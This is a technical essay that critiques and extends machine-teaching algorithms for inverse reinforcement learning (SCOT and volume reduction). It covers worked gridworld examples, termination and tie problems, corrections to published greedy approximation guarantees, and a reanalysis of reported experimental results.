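Brown and Niekum go through the list once and delete each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. One pass over the grid's constraints gives the following results. The minimum is the smallest value of the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, without scaling to unit length. Scaling would change the size of the minimum but not its sign.

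| Constraint tested | Constraints tested against | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | w1 ≤ w0, w1 ≤ 0.1·w0, w0 ≤ 0 | −1.539 | keep |
| w1 ≤ w0 | w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, w1 ≤ 0.1·w0, w0 ≤ 0 | 0 | remove |
| w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, w0 ≤ 0 | 0 | remove |
| w0 ≤ 0 | w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | −1 | keep |

The program avoids a serious mistake by deleting each redundant constraint before testing the next. Suppose the list still held all twelve copies of w0 ≤ 0, and the program tested each one against all the others before deleting any. Each copy is redundant given the other eleven, so the program would delete all twelve. The only constraint left would be w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, which allows weights such as (1, 0) that reward endless wandering. Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, warn of this danger when many processors test constraints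 at once. They also describe a faster method, due to Clarkson, in which each linear program includes only constraints already found to be non-redundant. It saves the most time when nearly all the constraints are redundant.

### Covering the list

The list U for the grid now contains w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0. Each start has one candidate trajectory.

| Start of the trajectory | Constraints it shows | Number in U |
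|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | w0 ≤ 0 | 1 |
| Top middle (grey) | w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | 1 |
| Bottom middle | w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ w0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ w0 | 1 |
| Top right | w0 ≤ 0, w1 ≤ w0, w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | 2 |

SCOT picks the top-right trajectory, which covers both constraints, and stops. Without step 4, the list would have had four constraints, and the top-right trajectory would have covered three of them. SCOT would then have added the trajectory from the grey cell to cover the fourth, w1 ≤ 0.1·w0, even though the learner could already infer it. Brown and Niekum found the same effect on larger grids, where skipping the step produced much larger sets.

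Volume reduction picks the same trajectory here, but SCOT doesn't need a sample of weight vectors or a threshold. Changing the discount factor to 0.5 or the grey feature value to 2 can make a volume threshold fail, but in either case U still has two constraints and the top-right trajectory still covers both.

For a partial set of demonstrations, the number of constraints covered is less informative than the volume of rewards that remain possible. SCOT gives the bottom-left and bottom-middle trajectories the same score of 1, although the first leaves 50% of the square and the second leaves 12.5%. It does not count w1 ≤ w0, which rules out many wrong rewards, because that constraint is not on the list. A teacher with time for only one or two trajectories may therefore do better to rank them by volume. The choice doesn't matter if the teacher will finish the list, since the learner ends up with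 the BEC either way.

### Why a constraint must appear exactly as listed

SCOT counts a constraint as covered only if a chosen trajectory shows exactly the same unit normal. This requirement is not too strict if the BEC has full dimension, meaning that it has an interior. A learner can combine constraints, but in that case no combination of constraints outside the list can imply one on it.

In the grid, the point (−1, −2.539) lies on the boundary of w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 and strictly satisfies the other three constraints. The nearby point (−1, −2.5) also satisfies those three but violates w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, so it lies outside the BEC. If a set of trajectories leaves out this constraint, the learner could choose (−1, −2.5) and would then cut through the grey cell from the top-right start.

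The argument works for any number of features. In a region with an interior, each non-redundant constraint forms a flat face with one dimension fewer than the region. Any other constraint that holds throughout the region can touch that face only along an edge or at a corner. If its boundary touched the middle of the face, it would contain the whole face, and the two constraints would be the same. So some point on the face satisfies every other constraint with slack, and a learner who has not seen this constraint could choose a point just beyond the face that violates it but satisfies all the others.

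Avis and Jordan state that a full-dimensional region has only one minimal list of inequalities, apart from the scale of each. Scaling the normals to unit length makes the list unique. A set of trajectories therefore produces the BEC exactly when it shows every normal in U, and the number of matches correctly measures progress.

The matching in step 6 needs the same tolerance for rounding errors as the search for duplicates in step 3. Suppose a program merges two nearly identical normals and keeps the first, but a trajectory shows the second. An exact comparison would find no match, and the constraint could stay uncovered no matter how many trajectories the program added.

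### Ties make the list ambiguous

This argument no longer holds when a tie leaves the BEC without an interior. Brown and Niekum say that SCOT works for stochastic teachers, who show all the tied actions, and it avoids the premature stop that ties cause in volume reduction. In the three-colour grid, where volume reduction stops before the learner has seen how red compares with white, SCOT's list has four constraints. Two together give w0 = w1, another makes this shared weight zero or negative, and the last makes red no better than white. SCOT has to include a trajectory from the bottom-right cell, because only there does the teacher show the last constraint, by not going up through red. Two trajectories complete the list, one for each of the tied actions in the bottom-middle cell, as long as the candidates include both.

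However, matching exact normals can miss some of what a learner could infer from a tie. In a new task, sand, grass and mud have weights w1, w2 and w3. Sand and grass are equally good and mud is worse, so the BEC is w1 = w2 ≥ w3. Given the tie, w1 ≥ w3 and w2 ≥ w3 imply each other. The linear program removes whichever it tests first as redundant and keeps the other, because nothing else on the list limits the weight of mud. SCOT then gives a trajectory no credit for showing the removed constraint, although that constraint would teach the learner just as much.

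This can lead SCOT to choose more trajectories than necessary. Suppose one route to the goal has two forks. At the first, the walker crosses either sand or mud, and at the second, either sand or grass. Another start leads to a single fork between grass and mud. Two trajectories along the first route, one taking sand at the second fork and the other grass, show w1 ≥ w3, w1 ≥ w2 and w2 ≥ w1. These constraints define the whole BEC. But if the pruning keeps w2 ≥ w3 instead of w1 ≥ w3, SCOT also needs a trajectory from the other start. Two trajectories would have been enough if the pruning had tested those two constraints in the opposite order.

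The excess can be much larger. Suppose ten different bad terrains replace mud, the first route has ten forks, each between sand and one of these terrains, and each of the ten forks between grass and a bad terrain has its own start. Two trajectories still define the BEC, but with an unlucky testing order SCOT selects twelve. The extra trajectories don't harm the learner, because any set that covers the list produces the BEC, but they weaken claims about how small the selected set is, including Brown and Niekum's approximation guarantee.

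This problem is an inference from Brown and Niekum's pruning and matching rules, and they do not discuss it. Avis and Jordan give a system of one equation and two inequalities with the same ambiguity, in which a program can delete either inequality but not both. Khanna notes that the non-redundant description of a flat region may need additional inequalities to encode its equations. The length of the description can also depend on the order of the tests. If three terrains are equally good, one order can leave three inequalities: w1 ≥ w2, w2 ≥ w3 and w3 ≥ w1. Another order can leave four, w1 ≥ w2, w2 ≥ w1, w2 ≥ w3 and w3 ≥ w2, although neither list contains a redundant constraint.

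A teacher could partly solve this problem by borrowing a step from Avis and Jordan's procedure. The procedure first finds the inequalities that hold as equations throughout the region, uses those equations to eliminate variables, and only then removes redundant constraints. The teacher could make the same substitutions in the constraints from each trajectory. In the sand and mud example, replacing w2 with w1 turns both versions of the mud constraint into w1 ≥ w3, so a trajectory that shows either version counts as covering it. The equations would need separate treatment, since there may be several ways to demonstrate a tie among three or more terrains.

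One could instead count a constraint as covered whenever the chosen trajectories together imply it, and check this with a linear program. But the score would then no longer have diminishing returns (submodularity), which the greedy algorithm's guarantee requires. Suppose U contains w2 ≥ w3, and a trajectory shows only w1 ≥ w3. That trajectory does not cover the constraint by itself, but it does once another trajectory has shown w2 ≥ w1, so it can add more to the score when chosen later.

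Some learners cannot handle demonstrations of two equally good actions in the same state. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) adopts Brown and Niekum's approach to selecting demonstrations, but its learner assumes that each demonstrated action is better than every alternative by at least a fixed margin. If both tied actions were demonstrated, the reward would have to make each better than the other, which is impossible. In one of the paper's examples, an action's probability of success makes it exactly as good as the alternative, and the most concise set of state-action pairs leaves out the tied state.

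### When the loop cannot finish

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT always terminates. For finite state spaces, their proof is that the algorithm must finish once it has demonstrated every optimal state-action pair, because the BEC is the intersection of the half-spaces from those pairs. This assumes that the candidate trajectories include all the pairs. Larian and colleagues similarly state that the region from a set of demonstrations equals the BEC if the demonstrated policy visits all states.

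The published pseudocode does not ensure that the candidate trajectories can cover every constraint in U. It takes constraints from every state, but generates trajectories only from the permitted start states and only for H steps. If a constraint comes only from states that no candidate visits, the algorithm can never cover it. The best available score eventually falls to zero, but the loop has no exit for this case, so it keeps choosing trajectories that add nothing. This follows from the pseudocode, though Brown and Niekum report no such failure. In their small grid illustrating ties, every non-terminal cell is a possible start, so the proof's assumption holds as long as the rollouts include both tied actions.

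The loop would fail in the six-cell grid if the teacher could start only in the bottom-right cell. U would still contain w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, which comes from the top-right cell, but the only candidate demonstration would give w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0. The learner would not need the missing constraint if it also always started in the bottom-right cell, because any weights in the interior of the remaining region would make it move left along the white cells, as the teacher does.

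If the teacher and learner could start only at the bottom left, the same missing constraint would matter a great deal. The teacher would move straight up to the terminal cell, and this demonstration would show only that w0 ≤ 0. The grey cell is two moves away, too far for one-action comparisons to reach, so the learner could infer weights of (−1, 10). It would then walk to the grey cell and stay there forever. Under the true weights of (−1, −4), its return would be −34.3, compared with −1.9 for the teacher.

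Ties between optimal actions can also put a constraint in the list that no trajectory shows. Brown and Niekum's formula for the BEC includes constraints for every optimal action in a state, but a deterministic teacher takes only one of those actions. If sand and grass are equally good and the teacher always takes sand, the formula includes w2 ≥ w1, but there may be no trajectory that shows it. The solution is to list constraints only for actions that the teacher's policy takes, as *Value Alignment Verification* and Larian and colleagues do in their definitions.

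A stochastic teacher eventually takes every optimal action, but a limited number of trajectories may not include them all. Suppose each demonstration is a single state-action pair, and SCOT generates ten from a state with two optimal actions. The chance that all ten show the same action is 1 in 512. With twenty such states, there is about a 4% chance that at least one optimal action is missing from the candidates. The loop would then never finish if U contained a constraint that only the missing action could show.

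Building U from the candidate trajectories themselves guarantees that the algorithm terminates. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which adapts SCOT for people, describes the algorithm as collecting the constraints from all possible demonstrations and then removing the redundant ones. Larian and colleagues build their list of constraints from the available feedback, and Brown and Niekum's proof for continuous state spaces takes both the constraints and the candidates from the same sampled trajectories. Lee and colleagues' method for human learners instead stops when no further demonstration would add to the learner's knowledge.

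With these changes, the algorithm can finish without teaching the whole BEC. If the teacher can start only in the bottom-left cell, a list built from the candidates contains only w0 ≤ 0. One trajectory covers that constraint and the algorithm stops, although the learner may still believe that grey cells are worth 10. A safer version would keep the full list from every state, stop when no candidate covers anything new, and return the uncovered constraints with the chosen trajectories. The teacher could then look for a new start that shows those constraints, or check whether the learner will ever reach a state where they matter.

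## What the greedy guarantees establish

Cakmak and Lopes support their algorithm with the factor 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and so do Brown and Niekum. The factor comes from the theory of covering problems, where a greedy algorithm with a fixed number of picks covers at least that fraction of what the best selection of the same size would cover. Neither paper applies it quite correctly. Volume reduction satisfies a bound of this kind, but a weaker one than the published inequality. The number of demonstrations that SCOT selects obeys a different bound, which grows with the number of constraints.

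### Both algorithms solve a covering problem

SCOT has to cover the non-redundant constraints on its list U, and a trajectory covers the ones it shows. Volume reduction has to cover wrong weight vectors, which it samples from the cube. A trajectory covers the sampled vectors that violate at least one of the trajectory's constraints, because the learner can rule them out. If N vectors are sampled and a share G(D) of them survives the demonstrations in D, then D covers N·(1 − G(D)) vectors, so minimizing the remaining volume is the same as maximizing the number of vectors covered.

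Let f(D) be the number of items that D covers. Adding a demonstration never lowers f, and it adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, if A is contained in B, then for any demonstration s

f(A ∪ {s}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {s}) − f(B).

This is because any item that s adds to B was missing from B, so it was also missing from A. Functions with these diminishing returns are submodular. In the six-cell grid, the trajectory from the grey cell removes 76.25% of the square if it comes first, but nothing if it follows the trajectory from the bottom-middle cell.

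With unlimited samples, the two algorithms have the same goal whenever the BEC has an interior. The consistent region always contains the BEC. If it also contains a point p outside the BEC, it contains every line segment from p to a small ball inside the BEC, because it is convex. These segments fill a cone, and the part of the cone near p lies outside the BEC and has positive volume. The consistent region therefore has the same volume as the BEC only when the two are identical, which is also when the demonstrations have shown every constraint in U. So the same sets of demonstrations complete both tasks, and the smallest such set is the same.

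This equivalence fails if a finite sample misses a thin region of wrong weights, or if a tie reduces the volume to zero.

Even when the goal is the same, partial progress can look very different depending on how it is measured. Larian and colleagues define the learner's ambiguity as the volume of the consistent region, but in their experiments they report the share of constraints covered as a proxy.

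### A fixed budget and a complete cover

Suppose a teacher can give only r demonstrations, and the best r would cover M items. At any point, those r demonstrations would together supply everything greedy still needs to reach M. At least one of them would therefore close 1/r of the gap, and greedy's next pick adds at least as much. Each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the previous gap, so after r picks greedy has covered at least

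(1 − (1 − 1/r)^r)·M.

The fraction falls towards 1 − 1/e as r grows but never goes below it. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved this classical result in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*. A teacher can improve on this guarantee by trying every candidate as the first pick, continuing greedily from each, and keeping the best result. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) give the guarantee for this method and for more exhaustive versions, and prove that no algorithm with a comparable number of computations can guarantee more.

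| Demonstrations allowed | Plain greedy covers at least | Greedy with every first pick tried |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% of the best | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 83% |
| 5 | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 65% | 69% |

*New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) tightens the classical bound when the budget is at least half the number of candidates. This rarely helps a teacher, who usually wants to give a few demonstrations out of many.

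A teacher who has to cover everything needs to know how many demonstrations the greedy algorithm will take. algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm* gives the standard bound from the 1970s, which is that the greedy algorithm uses at most H(d) times the fewest sets possible, where d is the number of items in the largest set and H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d. H(d) is at most 1 + ln d.

The proof gives each pick a weight of 1 and splits it equally among the items the pick newly covers, so a pick that covers five new items gives each of them 1/5. While j items of a trajectory in the smallest cover remain uncovered, the greedy algorithm could pick that trajectory and cover j new items, so whatever it picks covers at least j and gives each at most 1/j. The trajectory's items therefore have a total weight of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d. Adding this up over the trajectories in the smallest cover gives the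 bound.

Ho credits Chvátal with showing that the bound is tight (*Worst case analysis of a class of set covering heuristics*, 1982). Ho also found that other greedy scoring rules of the same general type do no better in the worst case. Wolsey generalized the result from set cover to submodular functions, as explained in algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization*.

The size of d depends on what counts as a demonstration. A single state-action pair in a grid with four moves gives at most three constraints, so the greedy algorithm needs at most H(3) = 1.83 times the minimum number of pairs. A long trajectory may give dozens of constraints, which loosens the bound. For volume reduction, d can be almost as large as the sample. With 100,000 sampled vectors, the factor could be about 12, and it is relative only to the fewest demonstrations that eliminate the same sampled vectors.

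### Three trajectories where two would do

A small example shows how much the two guarantees differ. An agent walks along one-way corridors with forks. At each fork it can step on an ordinary path or on one of 14 rough terrains, and both choices lead to the next fork. The path is better than every rough terrain, so the teacher always stays on it, and a fork with terrain i shows that w_path ≥ w_i. None of the 14 constraints follows from the others. The teacher can start in any of five corridors, and the last three columns give the number of new constraints each corridor would add in each round.

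| Corridor | Terrains at its forks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 8 to 14 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 to 4 and 8 to 11 | **8** | – | – |
| D | 5, 6, 12 and 13 | 4 | **4** | – |
| E | 7 and 14 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

SCOT picks C, then D, then E. Corridors A and B would have covered all 14 constraints between them.

Greedy volume reduction leads to the same mistake, even with exact volumes. After the learner has seen j constraints, the surviving weight vectors are those that give the path the highest of j + 1 weights. Each of the j + 1 is equally likely to be the highest, so the share of the cube left is 1/(j + 1). The first pick is corridor C, which leaves 1/9 of the cube, while A or B would leave 1/8. The second is D, which reduces the share to 1/13, while A or B would reduce it to 1/12. The third is E, which reduces it to 1/15, the share occupied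 by the BEC. The two measures of progress can also diverge, since the first pick covers 57% of the constraints but removes 89% of the cube.

Both classical results hold here. With a budget of two trajectories, SCOT covers 12 of the 14 constraints, which is 86% of the best possible and above the guaranteed 75%. It needs three trajectories to cover all 14, while the optimum is two. The bound allows up to H(8) = 2.72 times the optimum, or five trajectories.

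The ratio of greedy picks to the minimum needed grows in larger versions of the example. With 30 constraints, the greedy algorithm picks the four corridors that show 16, 8, 4 and 2 of them, although two picks would suffice. With 2,046 constraints, it makes ten picks, and two would still suffice. The greedy algorithm can therefore exceed any fixed multiple of the minimum number of demonstrations.

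A better algorithm cannot avoid this kind of worst case either. Corridors like these can represent any set cover problem, with one corridor for each set and one fork for each item. According to algnotes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee better than a logarithmic factor for set cover unless P = NP, so this limit also applies to teaching.

### Cakmak and Lopes's inequality has the wrong sign

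Cakmak and Lopes state their guarantee as G(D_g) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·G(D_OPT), where D_g is the set the greedy algorithm chooses and D_OPT is the best possible set. Their G is the negative of the surviving share of the cube, so it lies between −1 and 0. If the best set leaves 5%, the right-hand side is about −0.032, and the greedy set would have to leave no more than 3.2%, which is less than the best possible set leaves.

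The six-cell grid is a counterexample to the theorem. The greedy algorithm picks the top-right trajectory, which is also the best choice, and leaves 4.9% of the square. If the theorem held, it would leave at most 3.1%, but no set of demonstrations can leave less than the BEC, which is 4.9% of the square.

The argument behind the theorem is sound if the score is the volume removed, 1 + G(D) in the paper's notation, which starts at zero. Greedy selection then removes at least 63% as much volume as the best set of the same size. If the best set removes 95% of the cube, greedy selection must remove at least 60%, so it may leave up to 40%, eight times as much as the best set leaves.

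That guarantee is weak, because any single constraint already removes half of the cube. Using this fact in the proof improves the guarantee a little. After the first pick, the gap to the best set is at most 45 percentage points, and the remaining picks at least halve it, so greedy removes at least 72.5% of the cube. It could still leave more than five times as much of the cube as the best set does.

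The theorem is also stated without a budget, although the 1 − 1/e bound needs one, and the algorithm stops at a threshold instead of after a fixed number of picks. The same proof can give a guarantee for this stopping rule. If the best r demonstrations leave 5% of the cube, then j greedy picks leave at most 5% + 95%·e^(−j/r), so 3r picks are enough to bring the share below 10%.

The bound applies to the sampled vectors, so the algorithm must use the same sample throughout, and the bound carries over to the true volume only if the sample is large enough to measure it. Cakmak and Lopes also acknowledge that the proof covers only deterministic policies. With a stochastic policy, the algorithm may miss the best trajectory at each step, though they note that small errors cause only a small loss. For example, if every pick gains at least 80% as much as the best one available, the guarantee falls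 from 63% to 55%.

### Brown and Niekum's factor applies to a different quantity

Brown and Niekum state in their appendix that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations that define the BEC, citing the fixed-budget result and Wolsey's result together. Read literally, this is impossible, because SCOT cannot finish with 63% of the minimum number. A more charitable reading is that the minimum is at least 63% of SCOT's number, so SCOT uses at most 1.58 times as many demonstrations as necessary. The example with 14 constraints has a ratio of 1.5, which is within this limit, but the version with 30 constraints has a ratio of 2, which exceeds it.

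The logarithmic bound is the correct one for the number of trajectories. It compares the number SCOT selects with the smallest number of candidate trajectories that cover U. When a tie flattens the BEC, covering U can take more trajectories than defining the BEC.

The fixed-budget result guarantees that if r trajectories are enough to cover the list, SCOT's first r picks cover at least 63% of it. But covering most of the constraints does not limit policy loss. In the corridor example, the first two picks leave terrains 7 and 14 unconstrained. A learner could then infer that terrain 7 is better than the path, and its loss would depend on that terrain's true reward.

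The main theorem is a broader claim that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the whole machine teaching problem. The wording is the same in the conference version by Brown and Niekum, which leaves the proof to the extended paper. But the teaching problem is to find the fewest demonstrations after which a particular learner behaves well, and that can be far fewer than the number needed to define the BEC. In the corridor example, a Bayesian learner whose prior already makes every rough terrain worse than the path needs no demonstrations, but SCOT would still give it three. So even the logarithmic factor holds only relative to sets that define the BEC.

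Later papers make weaker claims. *Value Alignment Verification* describes SCOT as approximating the smallest set of maximally informative trajectories but gives no approximation factor. Larian and colleagues cite submodularity as the reason their own method selects greedily, but they don't repeat the 63% figure.

### When the learner enforces the constraints

These bounds matter to a teacher only if a complete cover leads to good behaviour. Brown and Niekum argue that it leads to zero policy loss if the teacher makes no errors and the learner treats every demonstrated action as at least as good as the alternatives. A single error can make such a learner exclude the true weights. If the teacher in the six-cell grid has true weights of (−1, −4) and once goes left from the top-right cell by mistake, the learner infers that w1 ≥ 2.539·w0, which the true weights violate.

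They name three kinds of learner that follow the rule in the limit. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives each candidate reward a likelihood, which is a product over the demonstrated pairs of

e^(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b e^(αQ*(s,b)),

where Q* gives the Q-values of optimal behaviour under the candidate reward and α expresses confidence in the teacher. As α grows without limit, the likelihood falls to zero for any reward that makes some alternative better than the demonstrated action. Maximum-likelihood learners use the same formula, and policy matching, which fits the teacher's choice of actions, has the same set of solutions.

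At finite α, the constraints only make wrong rewards less likely. Suppose the learner sees the teacher go down from the top-right cell. With α = 1, the true weights (−1, −4) give this action a probability of 42%, and the wrong weights (−1, −2) give it 23%. With α = 10, the probabilities are 99% and 0.8%.

The limit doesn't fully close the gap for short demonstrations, because the Q-values in the likelihood assume that the agent then acts optimally under the candidate reward rather than following the teacher's policy. If each demonstration were a single pair, SCOT would stop after "top right, go down", which still allows rewards that favour endless wandering. When white cells have a positive weight and grey cells a lower one, three actions tie for best in the top-right cell, so such weights keep a likelihood of 1/3 however large α becomes. These weights fill 37.5% of the square, while the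 BEC fills only 4.9%. With a uniform prior, the learner ends up assigning about 72% probability to rewards under which white cells are good and it should never finish.

The complete trajectory from the top-right cell excludes these weights. The proof that these learners follow the half-space rule therefore holds only if the demonstrations reveal enough of the teacher's later behaviour or the learner already knows it.

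### Rewards on the boundary

For a learner who ends up inside the BEC, Brown and Niekum require only that the reward not be constant, arguing that every standard method avoids degenerate rewards if it can. This condition is too weak to exclude boundary rewards such as (0, −1), which makes endless wandering optimal in the six-cell grid. It is also stricter than necessary for tasks that end. If every cell gives a reward of −1, the true reward is constant but still makes the shortest route optimal.

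*Value Alignment Verification*, of which Brown and Niekum are co-authors, corrects the first problem, which it illustrates with a similar grid. The paper counts a robot's reward as aligned only if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the human's reward. To test this, it replaces the BEC's inequalities with strict ones,

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0,

for every action a that is truly optimal in state s and every action b that is not. In the six-cell grid, this leaves the interior of the BEC and excludes both (0, 0) and (0, −1).

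The strict test is reliable if each state has only one optimal action, but it can fail when there are ties. Suppose an agent on a white cell can step straight to the goal or take a detour through a second white cell, from which it must cross either sand or grass to reach the goal. White, sand and grass all have a true weight of −1, and the goal has a reward of zero, so going straight is best, and sand and grass tie. If the teacher's policy crosses sand at the second cell, the strict inequalities require only that the detour over sand be worse than going straight. They don't restrict the weight of grass, because crossing grass is also optimal there. A robot that gives grass a weight of 10 passes the test, takes the detour, and loses 1.71 under the true reward.

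The paper's proof does not cover this case. Its argument that the teacher's policy is optimal under the robot's reward rests on the truly optimal actions beating all the others, but one of the tied optimal actions may beat the one the teacher takes.

Combining the strict test with the BEC fixes this problem. The learner's weights should satisfy every BEC constraint, and satisfy it strictly wherever the alternative is worse than the teacher's action under the true reward. Satisfying every constraint makes the teacher's policy optimal for the learner, which rules out the robot that loves grass. The strict inequalities ensure that the learner also ranks those worse alternatives below the teacher's action, so it loses no true reward however it breaks the remaining ties.

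Demonstrations can supply only the first part, because the teacher's choice of an action shows only that it is at least as good as the others. The second part depends on how the learner picks a reward from the region. If the BEC has an interior, a learner that draws weights from it uniformly at random will almost surely satisfy the strict inequalities. A maximum-likelihood learner with a large α also tends to avoid the boundary, because ties lower the likelihood. For the complete trajectory from the top-right cell, the likelihood approaches 1 for weights in the interior of the BEC but is only 1/144 for (0, −1), which makes three or four actions equally good at every step.

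Learners that use linear programming are more likely to choose weights on the BEC's boundary, because a linear program over a bounded region always has an optimal solution at a corner, and many solvers return one. Within the square, the grid's BEC is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1), all of which lie on the BEC's boundary. At the third corner, the two routes from the top-right cell tie, and a learner that breaks the tie towards grey loses 1.31 under true weights of (−1, −4).

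Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to choose a better reward from such a region. One is to maximise the difference in return between the demonstrators and a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. This excludes constant rewards, which give both the same return, but it would not exclude (0, −1), since a random walker sometimes steps on grey and the teacher never does. The other is to penalise rewards that make undemonstrated actions as good as the demonstrated ones, which moves the choice into the interior of the region. In the six-cell grid, requiring even a small margin between demonstrated and undemonstrated actions would exclude all three corners.

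## How many demonstrations each method selects, and what the learner then does

Brown and Niekum tested how many demonstrations each algorithm picks on ordinary tasks and how well a learner behaves afterwards, which can't be determined from worst-case bounds. They used random nine-by-nine grids with a discount factor of 0.95. Each cell had exactly one of eight features, so the learner had eight weights to infer. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, so all the counts in this comparison are of pairs.

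The learner used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a uniform prior and high confidence in the teacher (α = 100). It took 10,000 steps of a random walk through the weight space, kept the weights with the highest likelihood, and computed the optimal policy for them. Brown and Niekum then measured the policy loss and the share of cells where that policy's action was suboptimal under the true reward. They ran volume reduction with four sample sizes, SCOT with and without the step that removes redundant constraints, and a baseline of randomly chosen pairs.

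| Method | Pairs chosen | Policy loss | Cells with a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume reduction, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% |
| Volume reduction, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% |
| Volume reduction, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% |
| Volume reduction, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.67% |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.62% |
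| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% |

### Smaller sets that teach too little

Even with ten million sampled points, volume reduction chose only about half as many pairs as SCOT, and the learner did worse with them. It chose a wrong action in 15 of the 81 cells on average, compared with about 0.5 after SCOT's demonstrations, and its policy loss was several hundred times as high.

The greedy bound gives a second reason to think that volume reduction stopped too soon, and this one does not depend on the learner. When the demonstrations are single pairs, SCOT uses at most 1.83 times as many as the smallest set that covers its list. An average of 17.16 pairs therefore implies an average minimum of at least 9.4. Volume reduction's average of 8.45 is below that, so in at least some grids no choice of that many pairs could have shown the learner every constraint. (The argument assumes that no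 tie flattens the BEC.)

SCOT's learner still made a few mistakes, although demonstrations that cover the whole list should define the BEC. The likely cause is the learner's own inference. A random walk of 10,000 steps may not reach the best-fitting weights, and with a finite α, weights slightly outside the BEC lose only a little likelihood. The policy loss was only 0.001, so the mistakes were probably in cells where two actions were almost equally good. Single pairs could also have misled the learner about what the teacher does next, as "top right, go down" can in the six-cell grid, but this seems to have done little harm with about 17 pairs to learn from.

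### What a tenfold larger sample buys

Brown and Niekum write that sampling more points for volume reduction improved the learner's performance only slightly. Their figures show a somewhat larger improvement, with policy loss falling by two-thirds between the smallest sample and the largest. But the largest sample was a thousand times the size of the smallest, and the method selected fewer than five additional pairs with it.

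The number of extra pairs gives a rough idea of how fast the region was shrinking. In this test the algorithm stopped when no candidate lowered the estimated volume. With N sample points, this usually happens once the region takes up about 1/N of the cube. A sample ten times as large can follow the region until it is a tenth of that size, so the extra pairs must together have shrunk it about tenfold. The following figures are inferred from the published averages, and Brown and Niekum did not measure them directly.

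| Increase in sample size | Extra pairs chosen | Share of the region each extra pair leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ to 10⁵ | 1.30 | 17% |
| 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 1.50 | 22% |
| 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 1.80 | 28% |

These shares are plausible. The half-space constraints for the four possible actions in a cell divide the weight space into four parts, which average 25% each. A greedy teacher should do better than this average at first, then remove less as the region shrinks.

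If every further pair left 28% of what remained of the region, volume reduction would need about 700 billion sampled points to choose as many pairs as SCOT. The true figure is probably lower, because each pair would remove a smaller share than the one before. But even a few tens of billions would be thousands of times the largest sample Brown and Niekum tried.

A region can be very small by volume and still leave the weights poorly determined. The scale of the weights doesn't affect behaviour, so eight weights leave seven independent directions for the learner to determine. A region that takes up a ten-millionth of the cube and is equally narrow in all seven directions still spans about a tenth of the original range in each, because (1/10)⁷ is one ten-millionth. A sample ten times larger lets the algorithm narrow each direction by only another 28%. This may be why the learner was still wrong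 in almost a fifth of the cells when no sampled reward was left to remove.

Ties can also stop volume reduction early, but they do not explain this pattern. Ties have this effect however many points the algorithm samples, so if they were the main cause, the number of pairs would have stayed roughly the same across sample sizes.

### What the redundant constraints add

When SCOT kept the redundant constraints, it needed 66.74 pairs, nearly four times as many. A grid has only 81 cells, so SCOT demonstrated most of the policy. In a random grid with eight features, most cells produce at least one constraint that differs slightly from all the others, and this version of SCOT had to cover all of these constraints.

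The extra 50 pairs made almost no difference to the learner. Its policy loss was the same to three decimal places, and its error rate fell by 0.05 percentage points, or about one wrong cell in every 25 grids. Brown and Niekum attribute the small improvement to randomness in the learner's search. Alternatively, the extra pairs may make the likelihood fall more steeply near the edge of the BEC and so push the learner towards its interior. The difference is too small to show which explanation is right, but either way, such a small difference supports removing redundant constraints before selecting demonstrations.

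### Why random pairs beat volume reduction but not SCOT

For the random baseline, Brown and Niekum drew 20 state-action pairs from the teacher's policy. The average of 17.70 in the table probably counts repeated pairs only once, since 20 random draws from 81 cells would give about 17.8 different cells. The random sets were almost the same size as SCOT's, but the learner made about 15 times as many mistakes when learning from them.

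SCOT does better because it selects cells that show non-redundant constraints. If only one cell shows a constraint, a random set of this size has about a 22% chance of including it. But the learner can often infer something close to the missing constraint from other cells, so few wrong rewards remain possible. These rewards are similar to the true one and mostly lead to mistakes where two actions are nearly equal in value. This would explain why the random sets had a policy loss of only 0.015 despite an error rate of 10%.

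The learner's mistakes were much more serious after volume reduction than after random demonstrations. With ten million samples, it made less than twice as many wrong choices, but its policy loss was 37 times as high. It had received only about eight pairs, and its estimate of how some of the features compare was probably still wrong.

Random choice did better than volume reduction because it supplied at least twice as many pairs. The results include no random sets of four to eight pairs, so they don't show that random pairs are individually more informative. Volume reduction may well have chosen more informative pairs, but it stopped too early. The random baseline drew a fixed number of pairs, so it didn't depend on a test of whether the learner had seen enough.

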